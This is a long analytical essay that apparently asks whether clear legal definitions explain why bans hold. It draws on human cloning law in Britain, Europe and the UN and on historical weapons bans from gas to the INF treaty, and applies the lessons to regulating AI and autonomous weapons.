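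*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the text weakened overnight, though Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the sentence no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

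In September these governments accepted a definition by consensus, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate a prohibition. The reported arguments in November were about whether to accept new legal obligations at all, so vagueness was not the main obstacle.

But governments could accept unclear phrases in the September agreement because no prohibition yet depended on them. The chair called the definition a "working characterization", and Türkiye joined the consensus while recording its view that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. If negotiators attach a prohibition to the definition, a navy with automatic guns or an army with networked sensors will have a reason to fight over "operating together", much as the Pentagon fought over incidental blinding in 1995.

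## How sharp the line around human cloning is

A laboratory could tell within days whether a baby was a clone by comparing its genes with those of the supposed original, and nobody would need to know why the baby was made. However, a law that applied only after the birth could punish the people responsible but not prevent the cloning, so legislators have had to ban an earlier step, and the earlier steps are harder to define.

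### The steps at which a law can intervene

The scientists who made Dolly used a method called somatic-cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than an egg or sperm, and its nucleus holds nearly all its genes.

1. A scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg.
2. The scientist replaces it with the nucleus of a donor's body cell, often by fusing the whole cell with the egg.
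3. An electrical or chemical signal makes the egg start dividing, as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. The embryo grows in a dish for five or six days, until it is a hollow ball of a hundred or more cells.
5. A doctor places the embryo in a womb, or a researcher takes it apart to obtain stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue.

Reproductive and research cloning differ only in the last step. Most attempts fail. Dolly's makers fused 277 eggs with udder cells, placed 29 embryos in ewes and got one lamb. Scientists in Oregon completed the first four steps with human cells in 2013 and obtained stem cells from the embryos.

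A law can forbid making a cloned embryo, placing it in a womb, or bringing a child to birth. Birth is the easiest of these to recognise, and a 2004 New Jersey law comes close to drawing the line there. It defines cloning a human being as growing a cell through the "egg, embryo, fetal and newborn stages" into a new individual. Critics pointed out that somebody could start a cloned pregnancy and end it before birth without committing the crime.

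A ban on making cloned embryos applies much earlier in the process, but it also stops research that nobody intends to end in a birth. Implantation lies between the two and is a medical procedure that a particular person carries out on a particular day. Banning it does not stop that research. But placing a cloned embryo in a womb looks the same as ordinary fertility treatment, so an inspector would need to know where the embryo came from.

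### How cloning escaped a British definition

Britain passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* six years before Dolly the sheep was born. The Act barred anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete".

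Parliament had considered cloning, and the Act barred the regulator from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of "a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from elsewhere. But the scientists who made Dolly put a nucleus into an unfertilised egg. Their method involved no fertilisation, and there was no embryo at the moment of transfer.

The government nevertheless believed that the Act covered cloned embryos. In 1997 its lawyers had advised that a court would consider the Act's purpose, which was to regulate the creation and use of embryos, as well as its literal words. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, challenged that view in court. On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with him that the Act did not apply to a cloned embryo, because it could not be one "where fertilisation is complete". Klotzko wrote in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* that both the legal basis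 for research cloning and the means of preventing reproductive cloning had "simply vanished". Anyone in the country could now clone an embryo and implant it without a licence.

The timing of the ruling alarmed ministers. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori had announced plans to clone babies, and ten days after the ruling an American company said it had made cloned human embryos. According to the notes in the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, the government introduced a bill on 21 November, each house of Parliament passed it in a single day, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

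The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The word "cloning" is in the Act's title but not in the offence. The health minister Lord Hunt explained in the debate (Hansard, *HL Deb 26 November 2001*) that terms such as "cloning" "mean different things to different people" while the science is changing. He thought an investigator would need to ask only how the embryo had been made.

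Baroness Knight, an opponent of the bill, told the House of Lords that it left several routes to human cloning open. She said someone could put a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or fuse a human cell with an animal's egg to make an embryo that a court might not consider human. She also rejected the distinction between reproductive and research cloning, because in her view anyone who makes a human embryo has already reproduced. Hunt accepted that the bill was not comprehensive, but he wanted to close the most urgent gap while the government appealed.

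The appeal succeeded on 18 January 2002. *Purposive Interpretation and the Regulation of Technology* (Adcock and Beyleveld, 2007) explains that the Court of Appeal preserved the old definition by adding a condition, so that fertilisation had to be complete only if it had produced the embryo. In March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the same result without adding words. Lord Bingham decided that the phrase about fertilisation concerned when the law began to protect an embryo, not how the embryo was made. According to a summary of *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), he cited an earlier case in which a judge had accepted a tape recording as a "document". The judges also rejected Quintavalle's fallback argument, that the clause on replacing nuclei prohibited the new method.

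Commentators disagreed about whether the Lords had interpreted the law or rewritten it. The lawyer Emily Jackson, in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, noted that judges may not fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have wanted. She thought the Lords had avoided this by asking what Parliament had *not* intended. On this reasoning, Parliament could not have meant to distinguish between ways of making embryos, because in 1990 nobody imagined an embryo without fertilisation. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* argued that Parliament in 1990 knew about cloning and plainly wanted to ban it. The clause on replacing nuclei partly supports that argument, since it shows that Parliament had foreseen cloning, but only cloning that began with an embryo already created by fertilisation.

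The judges all understood the science and accepted that nuclear transfer is not fertilisation. Yet the legal position of a cloned embryo changed twice in about nine weeks. A cloned embryo is a discrete thing, but the drafters had described embryos by the only method of creating them that they knew. A law that identified dangerous AI by how developers train it today could fail in the same way.

### From a forbidden method to a list of permitted embryos

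The Lords' ruling did not settle how the 14-day limit on embryo research applied to cloned embryos. The limit ran from the day "when the gametes are mixed", gametes being eggs and sperm. Nuclear transfer does not mix eggs and sperm, so Adcock and Beyleveld argued that a laboratory could keep a cloned embryo for any length of time. They proposed treating nuclear transfer as fertilisation in law, whatever biologists call it, because both produce an embryo that could become a child. The 14-day limit would then have applied to cloned embryos. But if a court had read "fertilisation" the same way in the 2001 Act, a cloned embryo would have counted as the product of fertilisation, and implanting one would no longer have been a crime.

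Parliament rewrote the law instead. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* defines an embryo simply as "a live human embryo", and starts the 14-day clock when the process of creating the embryo begins. It repealed the 2001 offence and replaced it with a broader one. Nobody may place in a woman any embryo "other than a permitted embryo", and a permitted embryo has to meet three conditions:

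- It comes from an egg from a woman's ovaries and a sperm from a man's testes, with unaltered DNA.
- Nobody has altered the DNA of any of its cells.
- Nobody has added cells to it.

A cloned embryo fails the first condition, as would one made from an artificial egg, and an edited embryo fails the second. The drafters did not have to foresee or name these techniques, because implanting anything not on the list is illegal. The new wording, in force since October 2009, also dealt with Knight's objections. The Act forbids placing human–animal embryos in a woman, the older ban on placing embryos in animals now clearly covers clones, and the 14-day limit rules out gestation in an artificial womb.

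A list of this kind deliberately rules out more than cloning, so Parliament let ministers add to what it permits. Some women carry serious diseases in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy and have a few genes of their own. Doctors can help them avoid passing on the disease by moving the parents' nuclear genes into a donor's egg, a technique similar to the one used to clone Dolly the sheep. The child is not a clone, since its nuclear genes come from both a mother and a father. Parliament approved regulations allowing the treatment in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born through it.

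A list of what is permitted works for human cloning because nearly every pregnancy people want begins with an egg and a sperm, so legislators could describe the normal case in a few lines and forbid everything else. AI has no comparable normal case, and a list of permitted systems would be out of date within months.

### Europe's "same nuclear gene set"

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, defined cloning by its result. Its *Human Rights and Biomedicine (Additional Protocol)* (1998), which nineteen countries signed on 12 January that year, requires states to prohibit "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". The protocol defines two people as genetically identical if they share "the same nuclear gene set".

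The word "nuclear" is necessary because a clone is not a perfect copy. Its mitochondria come mostly from the egg, so a few genes will differ unless the egg came from the person being cloned or a relative on their mother's side. A ban on making people with *all* the same genes would therefore have missed most clones. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) adds that chance mutations do not exempt a clone from the ban either, and that the ban covers splitting one embryo into two, but not natural twins.

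Someone could test the definition by cloning a person and deliberately changing one gene. It is arguable whether the clone would still have "the same" set of genes. Most such attempts would be illegal anyway in countries that have joined the protocol's parent convention, which forbids deliberate changes to the genes of future generations.

The larger uncertainty is the meaning of "human being", which the protocol leaves each country to define. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean only someone who has been born. Under that definition a Dutch scientist could clone embryos for research, while a country that considers an embryo a human being would have to treat the same experiment as a breach. Like the laser protocol, the cloning protocol also depends partly on intent, because it prohibits only interventions "seeking" to create a cloned human being.

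The protocol has been in force since March 2001, but it still did not apply to the Netherlands in December 2025, according to the Dutch government's legal database. Laurance reported in *The Independent* that Britain did not sign in 1998 because it had not joined the parent convention.

### Why the United Nations produced no treaty

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty banning reproductive cloning. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, every member state supported such a ban, but they disagreed about whether it should cover more than reproductive cloning.

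By 2003 countries had made two rival proposals for a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state decide on cloning for research.

Supporters of the broader ban thought it was wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it. They also argued that once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop one from being implanted in a womb. Their opponents did not want to give up possible treatments for conditions such as Parkinson's disease and diabetes, and thought licensing could keep research apart from reproduction.

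In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly returned to the subject sooner, but states gave up on a treaty and negotiated a non-binding declaration instead. They adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States, Germany and Italy voted for it, and Britain, China, France and Japan voted against.

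The declaration calls on states to ban cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. Opponents of research cloning can read this as saying that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, while supporters can read it as banning only the forms that are. Britain voted against the declaration because the text did not explicitly allow research cloning, and said its own policy would not change.

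Both camps could tell a cloned embryo from a cloned baby, and they agreed that nobody should clone a baby. They disagreed about the value of an embryo, and a better definition of cloning would not have settled that. Drafts that separated research from reproduction more sharply also permitted more plainly the embryo research that one camp wanted to forbid.

### Where cloning is illegal in 2026

Several dozen countries prohibit reproductive cloning, and they have put the line in different places.

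| Jurisdiction | Making a cloned embryo for research | Placing one in a womb |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Australia | Legal with a licence | Crime |
| China | Legal under official guidelines | Crime in serious cases, since 2021 |
| Canada | Crime | Crime |
| Germany | Widely considered a crime, but the wording is disputed | Crime |
| United States (federal) | Legal, but without federal money | No statute forbids it |

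Germany has a similar difficulty to Britain's. The German Embryo Protection Act, also from 1990, describes an embryo as a fertilised egg, and German lawyers have argued about whether its ban on cloning covers nuclear transfer.

The United States has no federal ban for much the same reason there is no treaty. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw all human cloning, but the Senate split between that ban and a bill that would have protected research, and passed neither. The Food and Drug Administration says nobody may attempt reproductive cloning without its permission, though Congress has never expressly given it that power. More than a dozen states have their own bans. Missouri's constitution, like the British Act of 2001, defines cloning as implanting anything other than the product of an egg and a sperm. Many other countries, particularly poorer ones, have no law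 on cloning.

### How close anyone has come

In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the Dolly method, two macaques called Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. To produce them, the team used cells from a fetus and placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, two more were born, but both soon died. In 2024 another Chinese team reported that a cloned rhesus monkey, the only survivor from 113 cloned embryos, had lived for more than two years.

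These results suggest that human reproductive cloning might be possible, but that it would require many eggs and many women and would probably cause miscarriages and deaths. An attempt involving so many people would also be hard to hide.

Claims to have implanted cloned human embryos have come without evidence. Antinori said in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone. Clonaid never let independent scientists test the cloned baby it announced that December. In 2009 the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women, none of whom became pregnant. A genetic test could easily have settled Clonaid's claim, because a clone has the same nuclear genes as an older person. Zavos's claim was much harder to check, since a failed implantation leaves no child to test. A ban on implantation has a clear meaning, but outsiders can verify a breach with confidence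 only if the implantation succeeds.

### Embryos near the edge

The line around human cloning is sharp for only a narrow range of cases. If a doctor takes an embryo made with an adult's nucleus and places it in a woman's womb, every expert would agree that this is attempted reproductive cloning, and both British Acts and the European protocol would prohibit it. But their rules differ for cases only slightly unlike this one.

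| What a doctor places in the womb | British Act of 2001 | British Act of 2008 | European protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo with an adult's nucleus | Illegal | Illegal | Prohibited |
| One half of a split embryo | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator | Prohibited |
| Edited embryo from an egg and a sperm | Not covered | Illegal | Not covered |
| Embryo from a skin-cell egg and a sperm | Not covered | Illegal | Not covered |
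| Embryo model made from stem cells | Illegal if it is an embryo | Illegal if it is an embryo | Prohibited if it is meant to become a genetic copy |

Splitting an embryo produces two genetically identical children, so it is cloning by the European definition. But the British Acts do not rule out splitting, because the original embryo was created by fertilisation. Hunt relied on the regulator's promise never to license splitting for fertility treatment.

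In 2025 scientists in Oregon made eggs using women's skin cells. They put the nuclei of the skin cells into emptied eggs, which is how cloning begins, and then made the eggs discard about half their chromosomes so that sperm could fertilise them. About 9% of the fertilised eggs grew for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Any child born this way would have two genetic parents and would not be a copy of anyone.

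Editing has attracted more money. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards editing the genes of embryos, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. The techniques overlap with those of cloning, although an edited baby is not a clone. Scientists who edit pigs often change a single body cell, check the result and then clone a pig from that cell. No US federal statute makes it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Instead, Congress has used budget laws, which it has to renew, to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to do so.

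Embryo models are the hardest case for the definitions. Scientists make them by getting stem cells to assemble into something that resembles an embryo, without an egg, a sperm or nuclear transfer. In 2023 a team in Israel grew models that closely resembled a human embryo at about 14 days. If the stem cells came from a living person and a model could develop into a baby, that baby would be the person's clone. No model has come close to producing a baby. In 2023 Chinese scientists put monkey embryo models into eight female monkeys, and three showed signs of early pregnancy, but no fetus formed.

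Australian law already covers some embryo models. The New South Wales *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003*, which follows the national wording, defines a human embryo as "a discrete entity" that has arisen from fertilisation or from "any other process" that starts organised development. The entity must also have the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears, at about two weeks. When scientists in Melbourne made an early kind of model from skin cells, the national licensing committee decided that it counted as an embryo, so further work on it needed a licence. The scientists had thought of it as a model. The dispute was about what the entity could become, so the word "discrete" did not settle it.

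British law defines an embryo only as "a live human embryo", which is circular. Progress Educational Trust's *The empirical embryo* defends this wording, arguing that whether something is an embryo is "simply a question of fact, not law". That keeps the statute from going out of date, but somebody still has to establish the fact. The decisive test would be to place an embryo model in a womb and see whether a baby develops, which the law is there to prevent. In 2023 a group led by the biologist Nicolas Rivron proposed an indirect test, in which regulators would treat human models as embryos if the equivalent animal models began to produce healthy, fertile animals. For now, British scientists follow a voluntary code under which they agree never to put a model in a womb. Ministers can also extend the definition of an embryo by regulation under the 2008 Act.

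## Whether clear definitions are what made bans hold

The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning have held so far, although both are less clearly defined than their reputation suggests. Clarity may matter less than people suppose, or something else may have kept these bans in place. Two cases are too few to tell, so it helps to look at a larger set that includes bans that collapsed.

Scharre and Lamberth tabulated about 40 attempts at restraint, counting an attempt as a success if it changed what states did. They think success depends partly on how much states want restraint, which means weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. It also depends on whether restraint is practicable: whether the limits are clear, whether armies can obey them, whether rivals can check on each other, and how many states have to cooperate. They found that simple, total bans mostly lasted,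 while rules that allowed a weapon only in some circumstances tended to fail.

### Gas and bombs in the Second World War

Their best evidence comes from a single war, the Second World War. Britain and Germany both entered it with bombers and held large stocks of poison gas. Each feared what the other could do to its cities with either weapon. They bombed each other's cities for years but never used gas on each other.

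Restraint in bombing lasted about a year. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the existing 1907 rule protected only "undefended" cities and that Warsaw had defences. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could hit back, and kept any decision on "terror attacks" for himself. After German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, Britain began to attack railways, oil plants and factories in German cities, but its bombing was so inaccurate that it hit whatever stood nearby. On 24 August 1940 some German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and both governments believed they were only retaliating.

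Two countries would probably not have drifted into gas warfare in this way. A bomb that missed a refinery looked much like one aimed at the houses next door, whereas any gas attack would have shown that somebody had decided to escalate. Leaders could also control gas by keeping it in central stores, while bombing depended on crews finding their targets in the dark.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of a clear line, though, because gas had both a clearer line and a lower expected military value than bombing cities. Scharre and Lamberth argue that military value cannot explain the difference, because bombing cities achieved little. But governments acted on what they expected. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force after the First World War, had claimed that the effect of bombing on morale was 20 times its material effect, and Britain built its long-range bombers on that theory.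 Britain expected less of gas. Even when planning to repel a German landing, its commanders thought ordinary explosives would work better on the beaches.

"No gas" was also less clear than it sounds. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and governments disagreed for decades about whether that included tear gas. The United States said it did not, and used tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam.

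Submarines are weaker evidence that clear definitions make bans hold, because the rule that failed was fairly clear. Under old maritime law, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and see the crew to safety. A captain knew whether he had obeyed. But a submarine on the surface was fragile and had no room for passengers, and in the First World War Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on or ram submarines that seemed hostile. Germany mostly obeyed the rule in 1914 and dropped it in February 1915. It became more cautious that summer, after the United States protested about the sinking of the *Lusitania* and another ship, then gave up all restraint in 1917. The rule stayed the same throughout, and only how much Germany stood to lose by obeying it or by angering the Americans had changed.

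Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a total ban on submarines might have lasted. Britain proposed one at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused, so it was never tried.

### Where clarity ranks

Scharre and Lamberth built on two earlier surveys by American lawyers. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, looked for traits that successful weapons bans share, and defined success as a ban that is "both enacted and effective". As Scharre and Lamberth summarise her list, a ban is more likely to succeed if:

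- the weapon causes needless suffering
- the weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians
- it has not proved very useful
- armies have other ways to do the same job
- the ban is narrow and clearly defined
- earlier law already restricts the weapon
- campaigners and the public oppose it
- enough states join, including the ones that matter.

Clarity is one of eight traits that Crootof links to successful weapons bans. Scharre and Lamberth read her as treating a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important. She predicted that states would refuse to give up autonomous weapons because they are "uniquely effective". She also warned that it is tempting, and "not inaccurate", to regard every ban as one of a kind.

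Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists six criteria for how amenable a weapon is to regulation. They are its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it upsets the existing order, and its notoriety. Clarity isn't among them. He thinks effectiveness may matter most, and that states have resisted a ban on incendiary weapons largely because fire reaches dug-in troops that little else can reach.

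Watts's silence on clarity is not evidence against it, because he set out to explain which *weapons* states will agree to regulate, and a feature of the treaty's wording could hardly appear on his list. Elsewhere in the article, he blames vagueness for the weakness of general principles such as the ban on "unnecessary suffering". He also concedes that politics, timing and even personalities can matter more than any feature of the weapon.

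Scharre and Lamberth, who also put military value first, include in their survey a church council's 1139 ban on Christians using crossbows against one another. The ban was about as clear as any could be, since everybody knew what a crossbow was, but by the end of the century armies across Europe were using crossbows because they were effective. Gas provides a better test because the wording of the Geneva Protocol stayed the same while the circumstances varied. That clear line was not enough to restrain an army that had no retaliation to fear. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, but Germany did not use it against Britain, which could have answered in kind.

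The rival explanation includes stigma as well as low military value. Campaigners can borrow stigma from weapons that people already abhor. Rulers and lawgivers condemned poison for some two thousand years before any treaty banned gas. In 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a pamphlet that compared blinding lasers with the gas of 1918, because few people could picture an injury that no army had yet inflicted on purpose. Stigma has limits too, since the League of Nations' unanimous condemnation of the bombing of civilians in 1938 did not prevent the Blitz two years later.

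Other researchers attribute the success of bans to circumstances. Uppsala University (2026) describes a review of 80 years of arms control, which found that inspection lasted best where rivals had the most to lose from secret cheating and no other way to detect it. An essay from the Hoover Institution lists "definitional ambiguity" first among four obstacles to regulating AI under international law, but it credits inspectors and near-universal condemnation, not a better definition, for strengthening the ban on chemical weapons.

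### Gas shells, bullets and nerve agents

The gas declaration of 1899 was precisely worded, but it did not prevent the use of gas in war. It forbade projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French and British trenches. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that it had not broken the declaration because a canister is not a projectile.

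The loophole explains little about why this ban failed. Germany had already fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914, and 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians the following January. The October shells also held shrapnel, which gave German lawyers a second excuse, since spreading gas was not the shells' "sole object". Before long both sides were firing gas shells without offering excuses. They were desperate to break a stalemate and did not yet know that gas would fail to do it. A better definition would have deprived Germany of an argument, but probably would not have kept gas out of the war.

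In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, European governments agreed to give up exploding or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire tracer rounds, small grenades and exploding rounds meant for equipment, all of them under 400 grams and technically forbidden. States ignore the weight limit, which was the most precise part of the declaration, but their armies have mostly avoided bullets meant to explode inside a person.

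Governments also extended the prohibition to a weapon its text did not cover. In the 1890s Britain began making "dum-dum" bullets, which widen on impact instead of exploding, and told critics that the St Petersburg rule therefore did not apply. Other governments thought the new bullets broke the spirit of the rule, and some were happy to support a ban that would mainly affect Britain. In 1899 they prohibited bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body".

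"Easily" is a matter of degree, and no natural line separates the banned bullets from the rest. Finabel (2026), a centre for cooperation between European armies, notes that before the mid-nineteenth century bullets were typically soft lead and tended to spread on impact anyway. Police forces and hunters still use expanding bullets, and the United States has never accepted the ban in full. Armies have nevertheless not used them in battle, with a few exceptions such as hostage rescues. Everyone already understood the new ban's purpose from the older one, and this seems to have mattered more than a precise boundary.

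Canfil (2026) tested part of this idea by experiment in *Convergent Flexibility*. Canfil distinguishes vagueness from generality, which people often lump together as imprecision. A vague word has unclear boundaries, while a general word covers a wide category and so can include things its drafters never imagined. An 1885 park ban on "vehicles" would have covered the first cars, but a ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would not.

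The experiment asked 450 law students and practising lawyers to write advice on an invented treaty that limited each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. Canfil varied three things at random:

1. The treaty defined restricted satellites in either highly specific or more general terms.
2. The new satellite was either much like earlier ones or had an unusual orbit.
3. The lawyer advised either a neutral registry or a government that badly wanted to launch.

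With the specific definition, participants readily counted the familiar satellite as restricted but tended not to count the unusual one. With the general definition, they leaned towards restricting both. Working for the eager government made no detectable difference to their conclusions, although those lawyers wrote more about the client's credibility in their reasons.

This is good evidence about how lawyers read treaties, and it fits what happened in Britain when cloned embryos fell outside a definition that mentioned fertilisation. It is weaker evidence about what states do, because the invented treaty had no exit clause and nobody's security depended on the answer.

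Canfil's main historical example is doubtful. After Russian agents used novichok, a nerve agent, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, states spent about two years adding such agents to the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Canfil concludes that the treaty's precision had left a loophole. But the lists only supplement a general prohibition on toxic chemicals that have no peaceful purpose, so the poisoning was a chemical attack whether or not novichok was listed. Because the general clause covered what the lists had missed, the case supports Canfil's theory better than his account of it suggests.

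### Landmines, cluster munitions and missiles

States that join the landmine treaty of 1997 promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and the cluster-munition treaty of 2008 contains a matching promise. Both sound absolute, but Scharre and Lamberth show that the compromises are in the definitions. The first treaty permits mines set off by vehicles, even when they carry devices that would kill a person who tampers with them. The second defines a cluster munition as a weapon that scatters explosive bomblets, and then exempts any weapon that meets all of these conditions:

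- it contains fewer than ten bomblets
- each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to find and hit a single target
- each can destroy itself electronically
- each can also switch itself off.

Australia helped to secure that exemption because it wanted to keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank bomblets.

The public got a simple slogan, while armies got detailed terms. Scharre and Lamberth treat the two treaties as exceptions to their rule that successful bans are simple. The treaties might equally show that a ban needs two kinds of clarity, which can come from different wording. Voters and soldiers need a sentence they can remember, while the officials who empty the warehouses need a definition detailed enough to settle which weapons must go.

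Landmines also let us compare two sets of rules for the same weapon. A 1980 protocol let armies lay mines but required them to keep the mines away from civilians or mark the minefields. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, many of them unmarked. After a total ban in 1997, states destroyed or gave up more than 53 million stored mines. This appears to favour a total ban over rules on use, but the countries that joined did so voluntarily after years of campaigning, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

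Some countries joined the landmine treaty when it seemed they would never need mines, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed that. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, and Lithuania had already left the cluster-munition treaty. The treaties' definitions had not changed since these countries joined, but the threat from Russia had grown.

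The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had one of the sharpest lines in the survey. It prohibited American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whatever warhead they carried. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of these missiles, though both had valued them. The treaty lasted about three decades, which is long for a ban on something that armies want.

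In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by testing a missile that flew too far. Russia eventually put the missile on display and gave its range as 480 km, just under the treaty's 500 km limit. Both governments agreed on what the treaty's terms meant, so they argued about how far the missile could fly. Both had also come to worry about China, which was not bound by the treaty and was building missiles of the kind it banned. They suspended the treaty in early 2019, and the United States withdrew that summer.

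### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by how clear the line was and how much military value states expected the weapon to have at the time. Several placements are debatable.

| | Low expected value | High expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp line** | Weapons on the moon (held); fragments that X-rays cannot detect (held); bullets that explode in the body (held); gas, 1925 (held between powers that could retaliate) | Crossbows (failed); bombs from balloons, 1899 (lapsed); gas shells, 1899 (failed); submarine attacks without warning (failed); battleship tonnage, 1922 (14 years); nuclear weapons, 1970 (mostly held); intermediate-range missiles, 1987 (about 30 years); landmines, 1997 (most members comply); cluster munitions, 2008 (most members comply) |
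| **Vague line** | Expanding bullets (mostly held); blinding lasers (held so far); damaging the environment as a weapon (held); biological weapons (mostly held, with a huge Soviet breach) | Bombing of cities (failed); incendiary weapons near civilians, 1980 (mixed); where to lay mines, 1980 (failed) |

For the weapons in the low-value column, a clear definition made no visible difference. All eight bans more or less held, though four had clear definitions and four had vague ones. Human cloning would also belong in this column if it were a weapon, because so few people want it.

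The high-value column gives more support to clarity. Five of the nine sharp lines produced more than a decade of real restraint, and none of the three vague ones clearly did. But whether a ban covered possession or only use fits these twelve cases even better. All five successes limited what states could own or build. The other seven only limited how armies could behave in a war, when they already had the weapon and a reason to use it. Scharre and Lamberth noticed the advantage of taking weapons out of arsenals before a war, and it may explain much of what they attribute to clear lines. Clear definitions and limits on possession are hard to separate, because inspectors who count missiles or battleships need to know exactly what to count. A sharp definition may help mainly by making it possible to restrict ownership.

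Much besides a clear definition helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs, offered the rest civilian nuclear power, and relied on inspectors and on the difficulty of building a bomb. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, though many people had expected 25 or 30.

The table has no vague ban on *owning or developing* something that states badly wanted, which is the case that matters most for AI. The nearest candidate is the ban on biological weapons, whose scope depends on whether germs have a peaceful justification. It is in the low-value column because the United States had concluded that such weapons were of little use in battle, though the Soviet Union evidently disagreed. If biological weapons belong in the high-value column, one vague ban on a valued weapon has mostly held for half a century, despite the secret Soviet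 programme.

### What so few cases can show

These cases are not independent, so twenty entries in a table may amount to only ten separate pieces of evidence. The ban on exploding bullets led to the one on expanding bullets, the gas treaties built on one another, and the landmine campaign's success prompted the campaign against cluster munitions.

Hindsight distorts judgments of how useful a weapon was and how simple its ban was. It is easy to say that gas had little value now that armies have given it up, and to call "no gas" a simple line because it held. Whether a ban counts as a success also depends on the date of the survey. A writer in 1913 would have counted the 1899 gas declaration as a success, and a writer in 2010 would have said the same of the missile treaty. The ban on blinding lasers has not yet been tested by a war in which a major army thought such lasers would help it win.

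The famous cases may also be unusual. Matthijs Maas has compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. They are only candidates, because a technology that nobody builds may have been too expensive or not very good. But the length of the list suggests that treaties are only part of the history of restraint, and studying them cannot reveal much about restraint that happened without a written agreement.

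Restraint does not require a written definition, as a few cases in Scharre and Lamberth's survey show. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing, without signing an agreement. German soldiers in the First World War stopped carrying saw-backed bayonets after reports that the enemy tortured and killed men caught with them. Japan's rulers never outlawed guns, but from 1607 they controlled the gunsmiths and ordered very few weapons, and for some 250 years of near-total peace hardly anyone needed more. The bayonet and the neutron bomb were easy to recognise, as Schelling would have expected of unspoken agreements. In Japan nobody had to recognise a line, because the government controlled the supply.

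A clear definition is therefore not enough to make a ban hold, as the crossbow and Japan's use of gas in China show. It is not necessary for weapons of modest value either, since the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have survived with unclear boundaries. Clarity does seem to help, and the contrast between gas and bombing suggests that one way it helps is by stopping accidents and small steps from turning into a general breach. Whether a ban on something valuable needs a sharp line is still an open question, because the evidence consists of three vague rules, all about conduct in war.

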